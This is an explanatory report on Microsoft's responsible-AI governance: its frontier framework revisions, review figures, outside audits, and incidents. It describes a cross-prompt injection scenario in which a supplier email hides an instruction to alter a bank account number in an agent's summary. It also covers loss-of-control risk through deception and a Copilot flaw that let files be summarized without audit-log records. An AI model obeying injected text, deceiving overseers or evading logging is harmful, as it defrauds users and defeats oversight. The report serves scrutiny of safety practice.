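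| High | A range of general tasks worth several days of work, correcting complex errors itself; or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level |
| Critical | The whole process of AI research and development, at a fraction of the human cost |

A model's rating depends on more than the length of the projects it can complete. For example, a model might complete a software project that would take an engineer three days. If an engineer has to step in whenever something complicated goes wrong, medium is the closest fit, even though three days is well over "a few hours". The model rates high if it recovers by itself and can also do several days' worth of work on a market study or a budget. It would also rate high if it handled nearly all coding tasks as well as an expert, however long they took.

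Microsoft must then reduce the rating to medium. How to do this for autonomy is not obvious, because the dangerous ability is also what Microsoft is selling. For weapons, Microsoft can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and still sell its other abilities.

Microsoft could require a person to approve important steps, limit how long the agent runs or confine it to a closed environment. The system would then depend on people again, much as a medium-rated model does. But the model would be as capable as before, and the framework calls for a new evaluation to ensure that "capabilities are rated low or medium". Elsewhere it allows evaluators to consider safeguards in the surrounding system. If those safeguards count towards the rating, Microsoft can release a high-rated model fairly easily; otherwise it would have to make the model less capable or withhold it. The published text supports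 either interpretation, and the difference matters most when a customer builds an agent on the model and decides which approvals to keep.

### What changed in 2026

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* was one year old when the company revised it in February 2026.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Models to screen | Those that Microsoft expects, or is optimizing, to have frontier capabilities; any with more than 10^26 FLOPs of pre-training | Those under frontier rules in laws such as the EU AI Act and California and New York statutes; models that Microsoft substantially fine-tunes |
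| Repeat screening | At least every six months | At least every six months |
| Repeat deeper assessment | At least every six months | After a material change in the deployed model's risk profile |
| Tracked capabilities | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy | The same, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Discussion of possible improvements to the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
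| Publication of revisions | Where appropriate | Within 30 days, if material |

(A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, so 10^26 of them is a measure of how much computing went into the training.)

In the change log, Microsoft presents most of this as alignment with new laws and industry standards. Some of it probably makes the policy stricter. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs, a tenth of Microsoft's old threshold. But Microsoft also removed its promise to screen any model it expected to have frontier capabilities. An unusually efficient model below the legal thresholds could have fallen under the old rule but not the new one.

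The new reassessment rule changes operating policy. If Microsoft released a model in March and outside programmers found a way by September to make it much better at hacking, the 2025 version would require Microsoft to repeat the deeper assessment by then, whether or not it knew about the discovery. Under the 2026 version, Microsoft would repeat the general screening, but a new deeper assessment would depend on someone recognizing that the risk had changed, which general benchmarks may not reveal. In the new rule's favor, deeper assessments are expensive, repeating one on an unchanged model may reveal nothing new, and a material change can come well before six months are up. Microsoft could have also kept a maximum interval between deeper assessments.

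The change log does not list smaller edits individually. Microsoft removed the definition of "frontier capabilities", although it still uses the term to decide which models get a deeper assessment. It also removed a reference to automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before an answer. Microsoft may still do this monitoring, but it no longer gives it as an example. The company added screening after post-training, detailed procedures for serious incidents and a promise to disclose, where applicable, how outside evaluators took part.

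Loss of control is the most significant addition for AI safety. Microsoft defines it as a model's ability to undermine human control, for instance through deception, until people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model. A5 left this risk out. Microsoft has not set thresholds for loss of control or harmful manipulation, and says it is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept. Its caution is understandable, since a badly chosen threshold could give false reassurance, but for now neither capability has the four ratings that decide whether a model needs further review.

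### Models that Microsoft hosts but did not build

The framework mainly covers Microsoft's own models, and the 2026 version describes itself as governing "first party frontier model development". It also covers another company's model if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computing used to train the original. When Microsoft does not know the original figure, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than that.

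An OpenAI model that Microsoft offers unchanged therefore seems to fall outside the framework. One clause applies screening to "any model" under the relevant laws, which could conceivably include it, but those laws place their main duties on the developer. The remaining protections are the developer's own tests and Microsoft's checks on its platform and products. In 2023, for example, Microsoft built content filters into its service for OpenAI models and turned on a safety system by default for Meta's Llama 2.

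Microsoft can also delay an outside model. Its red team spent July 2025 testing Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, after an earlier Grok chatbot had praised Hitler. One source called some early results "very ugly", according to *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*, and Microsoft held back from offering the model to all its cloud customers at once. The article also says Microsoft releases most new OpenAI models on the day they come out. Microsoft may finish checking those models before release, or it may trust OpenAI's testing more than xAI's.

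The Deployment Safety Board provided a joint check on OpenAI's models, but it is unclear whether it still exists. Neither version of the framework mentions the Board or OpenAI. Microsoft and OpenAI revised their partnership in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized as a for-profit company, and again in 2026. Axios reported that the day after the 2026 revision, OpenAI and Amazon announced that customers would soon be able to use OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud. Until then, developers had needed Microsoft's cloud for most OpenAI services. Even if the Board still exists, Microsoft could no longer keep a model from business customers by refusing to host it.

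## Checking from outside whether the rules are followed

Outsiders cannot sit in on a Sensitive Use review or read a team's Impact Assessment. They depend on what Microsoft publishes, the few assessments by other organizations, and people who speak up when something goes wrong. The India test, for example, became public through a former OpenAI employee.

### Three years of figures

In July 2023 Microsoft promised an annual report on its program, a step beyond the commitments it had just made to the White House. Microsoft published the first in May 2024, and two more have followed. These are the figures that come closest to being comparable:

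| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Use submissions in a year | 300 in 2023 | Over 450, July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Sensitive Use submissions since 2019 | Over 900 in the 2024 report | Over 1,900 by June 2026 |
| Generative AI cases | Over 1,300 in 2024 | Nearly 2,500, July 2025 to June 2026 |
| AI Red Team operations | 67 in 2024 | Over 100 in 2025 |
| People working on responsible AI | 350 in mid-2023 | Over 400 at the end of 2023, more than half full-time |

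Microsoft switched its two main counts from calendar years to years ending in June, so the generative AI cases from the first half of 2025 appear in neither total. For Sensitive Uses, subtracting 900 and 450 from 1,900 gives a rough estimate of 550 submissions for the year and a half before July 2025, or about 370 a year. That suggests steady growth in submissions, while generative AI cases nearly doubled.

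One product can also account for several cases. Microsoft noted in its 2025 report that many teams came back because they were upgrading the model inside an existing application. A Sensitive Use submission may not lead to a full review, because the Office of Responsible AI first checks whether the project meets the criteria, but Microsoft uses 450 for both submissions and reviews in its 2026 report.

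The staff numbers are the hardest to interpret. Of the people Crampton counted in 2023, 129 were full-time. The later full-time figure, more than half of 400, would be over 200, so either Microsoft added at least 70 within months or it changed its definition. The main text of the 2025 and 2026 reports gives no new total, so outsiders can't tell whether staffing has kept up with the caseload.

### Refusals and pass marks

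These figures all measure activity, so a program that approved every case could publish the same numbers as one that rejected a tenth of them. Microsoft's 2025 and 2026 reports do not show how many releases the reviewers refused, delayed or restricted, and the 2024 report's chapter on release decisions gives only the number of submissions.

Microsoft could publish the share of cases that ended with extra requirements or a later launch date without identifying any product. Some caution about disclosure is reasonable, because unreleased products are confidential and a count of refusals could mislead. A team that expects a refusal will often fix the problem or drop the idea first.

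The most useful test results in Microsoft's 2024 report involve NewsGuard, an organization of journalists that rates news sources. NewsGuard prompted the image generator Microsoft Designer to illustrate false stories about politics and elections, and 12% of the 275 images were problematic. Microsoft improved its filters, tried the prompts again and reported a rate of 3.6%. The first result is good evidence because an outsider wrote the prompts. The second is weaker because Microsoft ran the test itself on prompts it had already seen, and it provides little evidence of how the filters would handle new ones.

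The 2025 report gives a similar pair of figures for Phi-4 Multimodal, a small model that accepts speech. The model inferred sensitive attributes, such as personality or country of origin, from people's voices in 27% of test prompts. An instruction not to do this cut the rate to 0.4%. But Microsoft released the model openly, so developers who run it can omit the instruction.

Microsoft did not publish the threshold that would have stopped the release in either case. Even if 3.6% was acceptable, a reader can't tell whether 6% would have been. Version 2 of the Standard calls for Responsible Release Criteria, so these thresholds should exist.

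The case studies in the 2026 report are even less informative. For MAI-Image-2, reviewers examined more than 2,000 images and found "only a very small number" that were potentially harmful, but the report gives no percentage. The closest example to a threshold is for a customer service agent on Microsoft's own website. Its team halts deployment if the agent misses certain "quality bars", which Microsoft does not specify.

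### What the Copilot Cowork review reveals

The best recent example of a published review covers the office agent Copilot Cowork. The Sensitive Uses team and the AI Red Team identified jailbreaks, harmful content, inaccurate work and cross-prompt injection as the main risks. In cross-prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page.

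The product team then ran custom tests and added safeguards. Cowork can access only what its user can already access. It refuses to evaluate an employee's performance, flags suspected prompt injections and labels its output as AI-assisted. It also asks for approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. Microsoft released it to a limited group in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

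This is fairly informative about design. A customer can check several of the safeguards by using the product, for instance by asking Cowork to rank the members of a team.

The exception to the approval rule could let an attack through. Suppose a manager tells Cowork to summarize the week's supplier emails and send the summary to the finance department. If one supplier has hidden an instruction to change a bank account number, Cowork might spot the attack, or it might send the altered summary without asking again, because the manager has already approved the sending. Microsoft reports only that tests showed "a higher degree of resistance". It gives no attack success rate and doesn't say what the resistance was higher than.

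The case study also doesn't cover what happened between March and June. The limited release was meant to reveal real-world problems, but Microsoft doesn't mention any, or say whether the reviewers asked for changes that the product team resisted.

### Outside scores and certificates

AILuminate, a benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons, tests a chat model's behavior by giving it 24,000 prompts in twelve categories of hazard and having other AI models judge the answers. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE received "very good", the second-highest of five grades. Microsoft says the developers whose models were tested in that round did not see the prompts beforehand, though its own experts belong to the group that built the benchmark. The test covered typed English conversations, so the grade is weak evidence about an agent like Cowork.

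ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organization. An independent auditor checks whether the company has suitable processes for finding and handling risks, and the company receives a certificate rather than a score. Microsoft 365 Copilot and its chat version were certified in early 2025. By 2026 Microsoft listed nine certified systems, including GitHub Copilot, Foundry and Copilot Health. The audits provide real outside scrutiny of Microsoft's processes, but they do not certify that a given product is safe, and Microsoft helped write the standard.

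Frontier policies have done worse. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded twelve companies' policies, including Microsoft's, against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria are demanding, and the scores apply to written policies, so a company could do better or worse in practice. The scores also predate Microsoft's February 2026 revision of its policy.

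Two other projects score companies on what they disclose. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) used public evidence to grade 16 companies on their 2023 promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did especially badly on securing model weights. This may partly reflect the method, because undisclosed work earns no credit and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public.

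The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academic researchers, uses 100 indicators to score what developers disclose about a model, its training and its use. In May 2024 Microsoft scored 62 for Phi-2, a small model whose weights are public. The December 2025 edition covered 13 companies but not Microsoft, so the 2024 score is a poor guide to how open Microsoft is about its current models.

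Over the year before its 2026 report, Microsoft worked with ten outside firms on general AI risks and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It also has testing agreements with the American and British government institutes. This may be the most relevant outside work, but Microsoft only names the arrangements in the report and does not give the findings.

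### The Ethics and Society layoff

In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the last members of Ethics and Society, a team that helped designers turn the six principles into product decisions. Schiffer and Newton of the newsletter Platformer first reported the layoffs in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (2023). They wrote that the team had about 30 people at its peak in 2020 and seven after a reorganization in October 2022. In a recording they obtained of a meeting about the reorganization, a corporate vice president told staff that Scott and Nadella were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

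The team had warned that Bing Image Creator could harm artists by imitating their styles, and had suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking those names. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the concerns. In response to questions about the layoff, the company said it remained committed to responsible AI and had been expanding the Office of Responsible AI and related teams.

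The later staff figures support that reply on headcount, but they don't show whether anyone took over the team's work with designers, which is different from reviewing a finished assessment. Version 2 requires assessments and reviewers but has no rule guaranteeing product teams independent help while they are still designing, so Microsoft could close the team without breaking the Standard.

### The Copilot Designer complaint

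Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineering manager, began testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time in late 2023. He found that the tool, which used OpenAI's DALL-E 3, could produce violent and sexualized images, sometimes from harmless prompts. He reported this internally, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. He then posted an open letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, and he says Microsoft's lawyers told him to take the letter down. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress, and in March to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, or at least to change its age rating.

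Microsoft said in January that it had investigated the techniques Jones reported and that they did not bypass its safety filters. In March it told CNBC that it had strong internal channels for such concerns and had encouraged him to use them. Within days of CNBC's story, Microsoft had blocked some of the prompts the story described.

Part of the process worked. RS3 in v2 requires ways to report problems after release, and Jones's report was investigated. But Microsoft's first answer addressed whether he had bypassed the filters, while much of his complaint was about what got past them in ordinary use. No public rule set a rate of harmful images at which the company had to restrict the product, so Jones and Microsoft had no agreed way to settle their dispute over whether the safeguards were good enough.

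Two months after the letter to the commission, Microsoft published NewsGuard's test of Designer. The test concerned political falsehoods and doesn't settle the matter. Microsoft has since updated its whistleblower policy to cover AI concerns, according to its 2026 report.

### The missing audit-log entries

Companies use audit logs to see who opened which files. In July 2025 Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarize a file without leaving the normal record of access. The user only had to ask it not to link to the file. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential documents this way without leaving that record in the employer's log.

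Microsoft fixed the flaw in August. Korman wrote in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* (2025) that the company did not plan to notify customers. He added that another researcher, Michael Bargury of Zenity, had described the problem a year earlier.

A year later Microsoft gave its own account, which presents the incident as a test that the company's security response passed. A separate internal logging system had captured the activity. Investigators analyzed over 90 million security logs and found no evidence of customer harm or confirmed exploitation. The account does not mention notifying customers.

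The technical response seems to have worked once it began, and the second set of logs was a good safeguard. Disclosure worked much less well. A customer who had relied on the audit log during those months, perhaps in a legal dispute, needed to know that it might be incomplete, whether or not an attacker had exploited the flaw. But v2 has no general rule requiring Microsoft to tell customers about a failure it has already fixed. Microsoft 365 Copilot also kept its ISO certificate throughout.
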